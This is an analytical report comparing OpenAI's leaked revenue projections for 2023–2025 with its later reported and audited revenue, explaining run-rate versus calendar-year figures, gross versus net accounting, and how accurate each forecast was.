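# OpenAI's revenue projections and what it went on to earn, 2022–2025

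## Which forecasts and which revenue figures can be compared?

OpenAI is an American company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It sells ChatGPT subscriptions, charges developers and businesses to use its models in their own software through an API, and has sold advertising since 2026. Microsoft, an early investor, sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and for years paid OpenAI a share of the revenue.

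As a private company, OpenAI had no duty to publish its accounts. But it spent far more than it earned and needed money from investors, who wanted to know how much it might sell in future, so it gave them revenue projections. Reporters have been finding out about these projections since December 2022. Now that 2023, 2024 and 2025 are over, anyone can compare the projected revenue for those years with what OpenAI earned. Dividing one figure by the other is simple, and the harder part is making sure that both measure the same thing.

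### How private forecasts reach the press

The figures usually come from anonymous sources or from documents shown to reporters. Ed Zitron, a journalist and harsh critic of the AI industry's finances, cites two typical cases in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*. In September 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI expected about $3.7 billion in sales that year, based on documents that a financial professional had reviewed. In October The Information, a technology news site with access to financial statements and forecasts, put the figure as high as $4 billion, which is 8% more.

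Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, argued that whoever released OpenAI's sales pace in 2025 wanted the year's forecast to look reachable. That is a guess about motive, but people who pass on a number do tend to have a reason. Forecasts that nobody leaked are missing from the record, and they may have been better or worse than the leaked ones. News stories also seldom give the prices, user numbers or list of products behind a figure, so readers often can't tell whether a forecast turned out right for the reasons its makers had in mind. Peers, in *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, wanted OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, to go public soon, because only then would they have to disclose their finances properly.

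### Booked sales and the sales pace

Calendar-year revenue is what a company records from January to December, and it is the figure that auditors check. Annualised revenue, or the run rate, is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to twelve months. A person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's finances told The Information in March 2026 that the company calculates its run rate by multiplying its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13.

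Annualised revenue figures from different months may cover different sales. When OpenAI told CNBC in June 2025 that it had reached $10 billion in "annual recurring revenue", it left out licensing income and large one-off deals, as Zitron notes.

The larger trap is to set an annualised figure beside a calendar-year one. Take a company that sells $1 million worth of goods in January and whose sales then grow at the same rate every month:

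| Monthly growth | Sales booked over the year | December's sales × 12 | Annualised ÷ booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12.0 million | $12.0 million | 1.00 |
| 5% | $15.9 million | $20.5 million | 1.29 |
| 10% | $21.4 million | $34.2 million | 1.60 |

The run rate in the last row is a legitimate figure, but it is higher than the year's actual revenue because it multiplies revenue from December, the best month of the year, by twelve.

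OpenAI's 2025 figures look much like that row. The company booked $13.07 billion in 2025 and ended the year at more than $20 billion annualised. A Reuters story carried by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, puts annualised revenue at $6 billion for 2024 and $20 billion at the start of 2026. If revenue had grown from the first figure to the second by the same percentage each month, the total for 2025 would have been about $12.2 billion, close to what OpenAI booked. The $13.07 billion and $20 billion figures are therefore consistent.

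The same gap between booked and annualised revenue appears in other figures. According to 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Anthropic booked about $4.6 billion in 2025 while announcing an annualised figure above $9 billion. The article also reports that OpenAI expected to book about $35 billion in 2026, half the $70 billion annualised pace it forecast for the end of that year.

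### Sales through a partner

If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross counting. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which is called net counting. The accounting professor Francine McKenna provided this example for *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the relationship with the customer and who has to deliver the service.

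Counting revenue net of payments to cloud partners would lower Anthropic's 2025 figure by only about 8%. KSL reports that Anthropic pays these partners about 16 cents of each dollar they bring in, and that such sales made up half of its revenue that year. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source who gave a range of 6–10%.

OpenAI's share of Azure's sales of its models was 20%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. Gross counting, which includes everything customers paid, would therefore multiply that part of OpenAI's revenue by five. The Azure share made up 5% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of $3.4 billion in mid-2024, The Information reported. That 5% is $170 million, from customer payments of $850 million, so gross counting would have raised OpenAI's total by a fifth, to about $4.1 billion.

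OpenAI also owes Microsoft 20% of its own revenue, and it reports its revenue before deducting that share, as The Decoder explains. A net figure in the sense used here is therefore still more than OpenAI keeps.

### The audited accounts for 2024 and 2025

Until mid-2026, OpenAI's forecasts could be checked only by comparing press reports of the forecasts with press reports of its revenue. In June 2026, Zitron obtained audited financial documents, which the Financial Times independently verified. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives the audited revenue as $3.7 billion for 2024 and $13.07 billion for 2025, about three and a half times as much.

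OpenAI had by then filed for a stock-market listing, and Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI's financials have leaked*, treated the numbers as a preview of what its prospectus might contain. A colleague at Fortune (2026) preferred to reserve judgment on leaked accounts until the final versions came out. That caution is reasonable, but two newsrooms had seen these documents, and one of them had argued for months that OpenAI's sales were much lower than the documents showed.

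The documents also list payments from two of OpenAI's investors. Zitron reports that in 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, paid OpenAI $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million. Together these payments made up 9% of the year's revenue, which would have been about $11.9 billion without them. This matters when revenue is used to measure adoption, because an investor has reasons to buy from a company it partly owns that an ordinary customer lacks.

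The Microsoft payment can also be used to estimate the difference between gross and net revenue. If all $303 million was OpenAI's 20% share of Azure sales, Azure customers paid about $1.5 billion, and counting that full amount instead of only its share would have raised OpenAI's 2025 revenue by roughly 9%. If part of the payment was for something else, the effect was smaller. For 2024 and 2025, then, confusing gross with net revenue distorts a comparison by perhaps 10–20%, compared with 50% or more for confusing annualised with booked revenue.

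### The argument from Microsoft's share

Zitron's earlier case was the most specific challenge to the reported revenue figures. In November 2025 he published what Microsoft had received under the agreement that gives it 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Dividing those payments by 0.2 should give OpenAI's revenue. For 2024 Microsoft received $493.8 million, which implied revenue of at least $2.47 billion, against the reported $3.7 billion. The same method gave $2.27 billion for the first half of 2025, against a reported $4.3 billion, and $4.33 billion for the first nine months. Zitron could not see how OpenAI would reach $13 billion by the end of the year. He cautioned that the figures might leave out money Microsoft paid to OpenAI, such as OpenAI's share of Azure sales.

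In April 2026 Zitron was still arguing that OpenAI would have needed $8 billion in a single quarter to make $13 billion for the year. The audited accounts showed that it did make $13 billion. Monthly revenue had reached $2 billion by the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year*, so the last quarter can hardly have brought in more than $6 billion. At least $7 billion must therefore have come in before October, compared with the $4.33 billion Zitron had calculated. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a blog post that praises Zitron for the June scoop, calls his earlier story of inflated sales "complete hogwash".

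It is less clear why the method failed. Perhaps Microsoft's records showed its share after subtracting what it owed OpenAI. That could explain the 2024 gap, since 20% of $3.7 billion is $740 million, about $246 million more than Microsoft received. But the shortfall for the first half of 2025 is about $405 million, more than the $303 million Microsoft paid OpenAI in the whole year. Some of OpenAI's revenue may also have fallen outside the agreement. Because the contract's terms are not public, payments made under it are a poor substitute for booked sales.

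### How $50 billion became $70 billion

On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* that, according to unnamed sources, enterprise sales had more than doubled since July. Nine days later, the Financial Times put annualised revenue at the end of September at almost $50 billion, about $20 billion less than the figure in Mills's headline. Sources then told Mills that the difference came from an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's number, because investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's.

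Accounts differ on who grossed the figure up to $70 billion. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) compares them. Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the figure to investors at an event. The Financial Times blamed the investors, and a source told CNN that the figure did not come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to a single investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

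Friar's percentage and OpenAI's second-quarter revenue make $70 billion implausible as a figure for OpenAI's own net revenue. An annual pace of $50 billion at the end of September implies about $29 billion at the end of June. KSL reports that OpenAI booked $6.7 billion in the second quarter, an average pace of $27 billion a year, so $29 billion at the quarter's end is about right for a growing company. A pace of $70 billion would imply $41 billion at the end of June, or $3.4 billion in that month alone, which is half of what OpenAI booked in the entire quarter.

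Gross counting may not explain the whole gap either. A person familiar with the numbers told Semafor that it would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate, although that amount would grow with partner sales. The investor may simply have applied Friar's 70% to the run rate of more than $40 billion that the press reported in mid-August, which would give about $68 billion, but no source says so. 董, citing Bloomberg, reports that investors who tried to convert one company's figures to the other's method concluded that they lacked the information to do it accurately. A $70 billion figure produced that way should not count as an outcome for any forecast.

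### Scoring a forecast

The measure used from here on is the outcome ratio:

outcome ratio = reported revenue ÷ forecast revenue

A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equally large misses in opposite directions.

A forecast should be compared with a revenue figure of the same kind. For a calendar-year forecast, that is calendar-year revenue, from the audited accounts where they exist. For a forecast of annualised revenue, it is annualised revenue on the date the forecast named. Suppose OpenAI had forecast $10 billion in calendar-year revenue for 2025. The $13.07 billion it booked is 1.31 times that forecast, but its annualised revenue at the end of the year is at least twice the forecast, so using the annualised figure would make a moderate underestimate look like a large one. Where a news story does not say whether a forecast counted partner sales gross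 or net, a ratio of 1.1 between actual and forecast revenue is not good evidence that the forecast missed.

Each ratio also needs to be read with the forecast's horizon, the time between the date of the forecast and the end of the period it covers. The New York Times figure of September 2024 has a ratio of 1.00 against the audited $3.7 billion, and The Information's October figure of $4 billion has a ratio of 0.93. Neither ratio is strong evidence of foresight, because OpenAI already knew its sales for most of the year by then. The December 2022 forecast had a two-year horizon and was made when ChatGPT was a few weeks old and free to use.

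## How did the December 2022 forecast for 2023 and 2024 turn out?

In late 2022 OpenAI told investors to expect revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. It earned $800 million to $1 billion in 2023 and $3.7 billion in 2024. Most of the difference came from ChatGPT subscriptions, which OpenAI didn't start selling until February 2023.

### The pitch to investors

Reuters first reported the forecast on 15 December 2022. Dastin, Hu and Dave (2022), in *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024*, cited three people briefed on a recent pitch, who said that OpenAI expected revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion "by 2024". ChatGPT was then two weeks old and free to use, and more than a million people had tried it. OpenAI's income came from developers, who paid a penny or a little more for 20,000 words of text and about 2 cents for an image.

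The forecast seemed ambitious when it was made. A recent share sale had valued OpenAI at $20 billion, at least 500 times its revenue at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly worth $29 billion* (2022). Some large venture-capital firms had declined to invest that year, and people at those firms told Reuters they doubted OpenAI could justify a higher valuation or compete with Google.

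"By 2024" could mean revenue during 2024 or a sales pace reached before the year began. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, settles this from documents that Fortune had seen. They gave just under $30 million for 2022, $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion in 2024, so the forecast was for calendar years. (On the other interpretation OpenAI still beat it, since its annualised revenue had reached $2 billion by December 2023.)

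The Information later reported that OpenAI's actual revenue for 2022 was $28 million. Mathews and Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say*, had heard it was about $35 million. If the lower figure is right, OpenAI was telling investors that revenue would grow sevenfold in 2023 and fivefold in 2024.

### Revenue through 2023

OpenAI has not published its monthly revenue for 2023, but reporters obtained enough figures to show how it changed. Taylor (2023), in *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month*, relays The Information's figures for 2022 and August 2023, and Joseph (2023), in *OpenAI annualized revenue tops $1.6 billion*, gives two later figures. The December figure comes from a Financial Times story published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI on track to hit $2bn revenue milestone as growth rockets* (2024).

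Isaac and Griffith (2024), in *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year*, report from investor documents that OpenAI's monthly revenue was $300 million in August 2024, up 1,700% since the beginning of 2023. That is an 18-fold increase, so revenue was about $17 million a month at the start of 2023.

| Period | Revenue per month | Annualised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, average | $2.3 million | $28 million | Taylor |
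| Start of 2023 | about $17 million | about $200 million | Isaac and Griffith |
| August 2023 | more than $80 million | about $1 billion | Taylor |
| Mid-October 2023 | $108 million | $1.3 billion | Joseph |
| "Recently", as of 30 December 2023 | $133 million | $1.6 billion | Joseph |
| December 2023 | $167 million | $2 billion | The Irish Times |

At $17 million a month, OpenAI would earn about $200 million in a year, so it could have met its 2023 forecast without growing after the first weeks of the year. However, "the beginning of 2023" may cover a period late enough to include some early subscriptions. Revenue for the year probably passed $200 million around the end of June, and by August OpenAI was earning that much every two and a half months.

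*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, gives annualised revenue for 2023 as $2 billion, the last figure in the table. The Information had reported $1.6 billion on 30 December 2023. Timing explains at least part of the gap. The Financial Times dated the $2 billion pace to December, while the $1.6 billion figure was published before the month ended, so it probably describes November or an earlier period. Still, a rise in monthly revenue from $133 million to $167 million would be a 25% jump in a single month, about as much as revenue had grown since mid-October. The two figures may also count slightly different sales, but no source says so.

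Either way, Friar's number is a sales pace, so comparing it with the $200 million forecast would make the miss look about twice as large as it was.

### The score for each year

The audited accounts that leaked in 2026 gave revenue only for 2024 and 2025. The best figure for 2023 comes from a Wall Street Journal report of 26 September 2023, summarised in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly exploring share sale on an up to $90B valuation* (2023), that OpenAI was telling investors it expected $1 billion in revenue that year. This figure is also a forecast, made with three months of the year left. If it was accurate, 2023 revenue would be five times the December 2022 forecast.

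The monthly figures suggest a slightly lower total. If revenue grew by the same percentage each month from January to August, the total for the year is roughly $840 million. If it grew by the same dollar amount each month, the total is about $900 million. Both estimates may be too low, because they assume steady growth. A model by the research group Epoch AI instead treats the start of subscriptions in February as a sudden jump in OpenAI's revenue, which would put more of the money early in the year. The total was at least $700 million, because ChatGPT alone brought in that much in 2023, according to Isaac and Griffith, which is already 3.5 times the forecast for the whole company. An outcome ratio between 4 and 5 seems about right.

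OpenAI's audited revenue for 2024 was $3.7 billion, 3.7 times the $1 billion forecast. The forecast in the pitch was "more than $1 billion", so the ratio may be a little lower.

OpenAI's forecast was proportionally closer for 2024 than for 2023. It was too low for both years because OpenAI expected revenue to grow sevenfold in 2023, and it grew at least thirtyfold. OpenAI expected fivefold growth in 2024, and revenue grew about fourfold, so the forecast was, if anything, too optimistic about growth that year.

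### What subscriptions added

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus, the chatbot's first paid version, on 1 February 2023 at $20 a month. In March it released GPT-4, a more capable model. OpenAI (2025) recalled in a court filing that people hailed GPT-4 as a transformative breakthrough. Subscribers were paying for a better chatbot than the free one, so GPT-4 gave many users a reason to upgrade.

A ChatGPT subscriber who joined in February 2023 and stayed through December paid $220, so about 900,000 such subscribers would have brought in the entire $200 million forecast for the year. The $700 million that ChatGPT earned corresponds to an average of 3.2 million subscribers over those eleven months, or somewhat fewer excluding sales of the business version, which launched in August. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users by November. A forecaster who predicted an audience of that size and assumed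 3% would pay would have come close to the actual revenue.

The old forecast looks surprisingly accurate if ChatGPT is excluded. If total revenue in 2023 was between $840 million and $1 billion, everything other than ChatGPT brought in between $140 million and $300 million, a range that includes the $200 million in the pitch. For 2024, Isaac and Griffith report that OpenAI expected $2.7 billion from ChatGPT and $1 billion from other businesses using its technology, the latter matching the 2022 pitch's forecast for the whole company.

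The match may be partly luck, because sales to developers also benefited from GPT-4 and the attention ChatGPT attracted. When The Information reported the August 2023 figure, it took the growth as a sign that app developers and companies, including the trading firm Jane Street, were finding more ways to profit from OpenAI's technology (quoted by OODA Loop). If ChatGPT had flopped, the developer business would probably have sold less, and the pitch might have turned out too high.

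OpenAI's record from earlier in 2022 makes that easy to believe. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reports that the company's most-cited goal that year was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president. Altman had told staff that Microsoft's leaders wanted to see that figure before they would justify another investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI earned $28 million. The $100 million was a target set to satisfy an investor rather than a forecast, and the figure in the notes may not refer to calendar-year sales. But the company was then struggling to sell its models to developers as fast as it had hoped.

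### Did the pitch take ChatGPT into account?

No available source gives the date of OpenAI's pitch or specifies whether the $200 million included any subscriptions. Circumstantial evidence suggests that the pitch predates ChatGPT. OpenAI and Microsoft began negotiating in the summer of 2022, while OpenAI was still building the chatbot. Documents sent to investors aimed to close a deal by the end of that year, according to a Semafor report cited in Fortune (2023). A company would normally send such documents well before December. The papers Kahn describes also gave 2022 revenue as a projection, so they were written before the year ended. OpenAI could still have revised the pitch in the first two weeks of December.

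Kahn does connect the forecast with the chatbot, writing that OpenAI expected revenue to ramp up with ChatGPT as a "siren song" to lure customers. A caption in the same article labels the $1 billion as ChatGPT's own expected revenue. That can't be right, because the caption puts the figure in the same series as the $30 million for 2022, when ChatGPT was free and existed for only the last month of the year. The "siren song" line is more plausible, but it describes a free chatbot attracting customers for other products and doesn't imply that OpenAI had planned to charge for the chatbot.

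OpenAI's actions that winter suggest that it had no such plan ready. Alan Cowen, a former Google researcher who ran the startup Hume AI, told Reuters, "I don't think OpenAI intended to make a business out of ChatGPT." Cowen saw it as a demo that also collected free feedback, and thought OpenAI was considering charging only because use had grown faster than expected. In December Altman said that the company would have to make money from ChatGPT "somehow at some point". By mid-January Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was texting Altman to ask when subscriptions would start. Altman replied that the only real reason to hurry was that "we are just so out of capacity". Two weeks later ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most OpenAI could serve, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. OpenAI introduced subscriptions, which would go on to earn most of its revenue,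 partly to manage this excess demand.

### Poor foresight or an outdated pitch?

OpenAI seems to have failed to foresee demand for its own product, and its executives more or less agree. Altman told an audience in January 2023 that he "would have expected maybe one order of magnitude less of everything". Greg Brockman, the company's president, admitted he had doubted that the chatbot would work at all. Early testers had not known what to talk to it about, and OpenAI had set it aside for a while to try building expert chatbots instead. Friar wrote in 2026 that adoption came "on a scale that no one predicted". These remarks all came after the fact and make OpenAI look good, but a company that had expected tens of millions of users would have arranged more computing capacity, and probably a way to charge them.

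A defender of the forecast could argue that the pitch described a business selling models to developers, which ChatGPT then overtook. The revenue split supports this, since developer revenue came in near the forecast in both years. On this view, OpenAI's estimate was reasonable for the products it had in mind, and judging it against ChatGPT's sales is a bit unfair.

The defence explains the numbers better, but OpenAI still failed to foresee what ChatGPT would be worth. Investors were buying a share of the whole company, including whatever it was about to release, and OpenAI was building ChatGPT while it was raising the money. By Altman's account, the board had been discussing a chat product for months. A ratio of 5 is therefore strong evidence that the company could not value a new kind of product before launch, but much weaker evidence about how well it predicts sales of something people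 already buy.

### Forecasts for the end of 2024

By the end of December 2023, OpenAI had been selling subscriptions for eleven months. The Information reported then that some of its managers thought annualised revenue could pass $5 billion by the end of 2024, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Despite drama, ChatGPT maker OpenAI is growing revenue at a rapid pace* (2024). Palazzolo, in *Why the New York Times' Case Against OpenAI is Stronger*, called the figure an ambitious new year's resolution and wondered whether OpenAI was overpromising. By June 2024 annualised revenue was $3.4 billion, a figure Altman reportedly shared at a company-wide meeting, according to Quartz.

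OpenAI ended 2024 above $5 billion. VOV World's *OpenAI hits 10 billion USD in annual recurring revenue* gives around $5.5 billion for the year, excluding licensing income and one-off deals, while Friar gives $6 billion. The outcome ratio, relative to $5 billion, is therefore 1.1 or 1.2. The forecast was made twelve months ahead, about the same as the forecast for 2023, which was too low by a factor of four or five.

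The improvement is real, but the comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should. The $5 billion was what some managers believed possible, and no report says that OpenAI gave it to investors as a projection. More cautious colleagues may have had lower numbers that the press never reported. OpenAI told investors that autumn to expect "many billions more" in 2024, according to the Wall Street Journal, but that is too vague to check against the results. The managers' figure was also bold, since it required sales to grow to two and a half times December's pace of $2 billion, but sales ended up tripling.

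## How close were the forecasts for 2025?

OpenAI's forecasts for 2025 were much closer than its early ones. In September 2024 it told investors to expect $11.6 billion in revenue, and it earned $13.07 billion, 13% more. The forecasts it gave investors during 2025 came within 3%. Some of that accuracy looks like luck, because SoftBank paid OpenAI about $2 billion less than it had pledged, and other customers seem to have paid about $2.5 billion more than OpenAI expected.

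### The forecasts and their scores

The $11.6 billion figure comes from documents that the New York Times saw while OpenAI was raising $7 billion. CNBC separately confirmed it, according to *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024). Six months later, *OpenAI Expects Revenue Will Triple to $12.7 Billion This Year* (Lipschultz and Ghaffary, 2025) cited one anonymous source for a figure of $12.7 billion. The Information reported a forecast of $13 billion in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion*, and one of about $13 billion in September, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*.

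In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that revenue for the year would be "well more" than $13 billion, as reported in The Daily Upside's *Trillion-Dollar Questions Bubble to the Top for OpenAI*. He also predicted that annualised revenue would pass $20 billion by the end of the year. It reached $21.4 billion, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI hit $25B annualized revenue by February's end*.

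| Reported | Forecast for 2025 | Months left | Outcome ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | more than $4 billion, annualised | 23 | at most 5.4 | The Irish Times |
| September 2024 | $11.6 billion | 15 | 1.13 | Ma |
| March 2025 | $12.7 billion | 9 | 1.03 | Lipschultz and Ghaffary |
| April 2025 | $13 billion | 8 | 1.01 | The Decoder |
| September 2025 | about $13 billion | 4 | 1.01 | The Decoder |
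| November 2025 | "well more" than $13 billion | 2 | below 1 | The Daily Upside |
| November 2025 | more than $20 billion, annualised | 2 | at most 1.07 | Altman |

The March and April figures are almost certainly the same forecast. Both reports give projected revenue of about $29 billion in 2026 and $125 billion in 2029. The September forecast was also about $300 million above the earlier one, which is consistent with an earlier figure of $12.7 billion but not $13 billion. Counting the March and April figures as one leaves three separate calendar-year forecasts from investor documents, dating from fifteen, nine and four months before the end of 2025. Revenue exceeded them by 13%, 3% and 0.5%, respectively.

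The February 2024 figure fits the pattern less well than it seems to. The Financial Times story, carried by The Irish Times, reported that OpenAI believed it could "more than double" its $2 billion annualised pace in 2025. A later version of the story, excerpted by OODA Loop, makes clear that this meant the run rate. Zafar (2024), in *Sam Altman's OpenAI Aims To Earn $4 Billion In Sales In 2025*, treated it as a forecast of sales for the year, which would give a ratio of 3.3. OpenAI's run rate had already passed $4 billion before 2025 began, but "more than double" only sets a minimum, so the company may have expected a good deal more.

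### How much did OpenAI already know?

The September 2024 documents also correctly forecast revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024. Although eight months of the year were over, the forecast still depended on further growth. If monthly revenue rose steadily from $167 million in December 2023 to the $300 million that OpenAI earned in August, the first eight months would have brought in about $1.9 billion. That would have left $1.8 billion to earn in the last four months, or $450 million a month, 50% more than in August.

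The September 2025 forecast of $13 billion for the year also depended on much higher revenue in the later months. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg reported in *OpenAI's First Half Results* that revenue was about $4.3 billion from January to June, so the second half had to bring in twice as much as the first, and it did. OpenAI knew its July and August sales when it made the forecast, but it still accurately predicted several months of fast growth.

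Comparing OpenAI's forecast with a simple extrapolation helps test how much its inside knowledge helped. In September 2024, an outsider who assumed that monthly revenue would keep growing by about 7.6% a month, as it had since December 2023, would have predicted $8.0 billion for 2025. The outcome ratio would have been 1.63, much worse than OpenAI's 1.13. OpenAI correctly expected growth to speed up.

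Simply assuming that revenue would keep growing at the same rate would have given a more accurate forecast for 2025 than OpenAI's. Annual revenue was on course to rise from about $1 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024, and growth at the same rate would bring it to $13.7 billion in 2025, within 5% of the actual figure. This estimate is less accurate if 2023 revenue was really $840 million, because it then rises to $16.3 billion.

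Epoch AI later estimated that annualised revenue grew 3.2-fold a year between December 2023 and August 2025. Starting from $2 billion, that trend leads to $20.5 billion at the end of 2025, close to the actual $21.4 billion. Because Epoch fitted the trend to data through August, only the months after that test its accuracy. Epoch also estimated that revenue had been growing 13.8-fold a year for most of 2023. Extending that trend through 2024 would have predicted annualised revenue of almost $28 billion by December, more than four times too high. Outsiders could match OpenAI's accuracy by simple extrapolation, but only if they chose the right period to extrapolate from.

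### SoftBank's missing $2 billion

In February 2025, SoftBank Group (2025) announced that it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products across its companies. According to the leaked accounts, SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025, or 29% of the amount pledged for a full year.

Without that money, OpenAI's revenue would have been $12.2 billion. This is still 5% above the September 2024 forecast, which OpenAI made before SoftBank's announcement, but 4% below the March 2025 forecast. In mid-2025 The Information judged the $13 billion goal "more than reasonable" even without SoftBank's "guaranteed" $3 billion. That was slightly too optimistic, since $12.2 billion is 6% below the goal.

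But removing SoftBank from the result and not from the forecast is unfair to OpenAI. The early 2025 forecast included $3 billion from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. SoftBank's annual pledge was also $3 billion, and The Decoder describes it as money for agent products. If the $12.7 billion forecast included the whole pledge, OpenAI expected $9.7 billion from everyone else, who paid $12.2 billion, which makes the outcome ratio 1.26.

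On this reading, the forecast was close because two large errors nearly cancelled out. SoftBank paid $2.1 billion less than expected and other customers paid $2.5 billion more, so total revenue was $0.4 billion above the forecast. The forecast for other customers had also become less accurate as 2025 approached and began. Their actual revenue was 1.05 times the September 2024 forecast, but 1.26 times the March 2025 one. No source confirms that OpenAI counted the full $3 billion from SoftBank, and it may have allowed for a slow start. Still, when OpenAI revised the forecast in September 2025, it cut expected revenue from agents to about $1 billion, roughly what SoftBank ended up paying.

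### What customers bought

The Information's reports give the expected revenue for each product:

| Product | Early 2025 forecast | September 2025 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $8 billion | almost $10 billion |
| API sales to developers and businesses | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Agents | $3 billion | $1 billion |

OpenAI had expected to become less dependent on ChatGPT. The chatbot was supposed to bring in 73% of revenue in 2024, according to the September 2024 documents, and about 62% in 2025. By September 2025, OpenAI expected ChatGPT's share to be more than 75%. The Information reported at the time that ChatGPT revenue was growing faster than the company had projected six months earlier.

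The final split between consumer and business revenue can only be estimated. An OpenAI executive said the company was about 70% consumer and 30% enterprise, according to Briefly's *Top OpenAI exec dishes at a Goldman Sachs conference*. If this describes revenue and held for the full year, consumers paid about $9.1 billion and businesses about $3.9 billion. Business versions of ChatGPT brought in around $2 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. That leaves about $1.9 billion for the API and anything else, so OpenAI's forecast for developer sales seems to have been about right, as in 2023 and 2024.

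The same estimate puts ChatGPT's revenue at about $11 billion, including the business versions. That matches the combined forecasts of $8 billion for ChatGPT and $3 billion for agents, so OpenAI may have predicted demand for both correctly but sold its agents as part of ChatGPT. It did plan to build Operator, its first agent, more deeply into ChatGPT. However, EMARKETER, in *OpenAI's ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks*, took the lower forecast as a sign that agents weren't meeting expectations.

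The planned prices are another reason to doubt that OpenAI predicted its products correctly. It reportedly planned to charge $2,000 to $20,000 a month for an agent, while ChatGPT subscriptions cost $20 to $200. A business that pays $2,000 a month for an agent is treating it as something close to a worker, unlike a person who pays $20 for a chatbot that can also book a table, even if the two kinds of sale add up to the same revenue.

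### The price rise that didn't come

OpenAI's September 2024 documents also included a plan to raise the price of ChatGPT from $20 a month to $22 by the end of that year, and to $44 within five years. In April 2025 the cheapest subscription still cost $20.

OpenAI gave up little revenue by not raising ChatGPT's monthly price by $2. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that ChatGPT had 15.5 million paying users in January 2025. If each had paid $2 more a month, OpenAI would have earned an extra $370 million a year, about 3% of the $11.6 billion forecast. The forgone revenue grew as more people subscribed, but OpenAI had also introduced a $200-a-month plan, ChatGPT Pro, which FutureSearch estimated was bringing in $300 million a year.

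OpenAI therefore beat its revenue forecast mainly by selling more subscriptions. At $20 a month, $9.1 billion from consumers implies an average of 38 million subscribers through 2025, or somewhat fewer because some paid for Pro. Even a figure well below that would be about twice FutureSearch's January estimate. For a record of paid adoption, the error in subscriber numbers matters more than the 13% error in total revenue, because OpenAI had expected to earn more from each subscriber on the basic plan and instead gained more subscribers at the old price.

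### The "$10 billion projection"

On 20 February 2026, Babu and Rooprai reported for Reuters that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13 billion, above its "$10 billion projection". Their source, one anonymous person, also said that OpenAI had spent $8 billion, less than its $9 billion target. That same month, according to The Decoder, The Information reported from internal documents that OpenAI had beaten its own forecast by $100 million. The two reports differ widely on the margin, which is about 30% in the first and less than 1% in the second.

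None of the known forecasts for OpenAI's total revenue in 2025 was $10 billion, but the spending target helps narrow down the number's source. The $8 billion is cash burn (cash outflow minus inflow) rather than total costs, which were $34 billion. In early 2025, OpenAI forecast that it would burn about $7 billion that year, and in the third quarter it raised the forecast to $9 billion. The $9 billion target therefore seems to come from the later forecast, which put revenue at about $13 billion.

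That later forecast did include almost $10 billion for ChatGPT alone, which the source or the reporters may have mistaken for the company's total. Efrati and Muppidi also wrote in *OpenAI's $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem* that ChatGPT was closing in on $10 billion in subscription revenue for the year. Alternatively, someone may have subtracted SoftBank's $3 billion from the $13 billion goal, or OpenAI may have had a cautious internal budget that never leaked. It is less likely that someone confused the projection with the $10 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI announced in June 2025, which Willison quotes from CNBC, because that was a result rather than a projection.

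Wherever the $10 billion figure came from, it is a poor baseline, because investors had seen a forecast of $11.6 billion before the year began and $12.7 billion by March. Compared with the forecasts from early 2025, OpenAI's revenue was 3% higher than expected and it burned about 14% more cash. Compared with the Reuters source's baselines, its revenue was 30% higher than expected and it spent less than planned. The second comparison is much more flattering to OpenAI, which was then trying to raise more than $100 billion.

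### Altman's predictions in November

Altman's claim of "well more" than $13 billion in revenue was wrong, or at best very generous. Revenue passed $13 billion by $70 million, about half of one percent. Friar had given a similar outlook in September, according to The Daily Upside. Oddly, the company's leaders were too optimistic late in the year, when most of the sales were already booked, even though the forecast in their own investor documents was almost exactly right.

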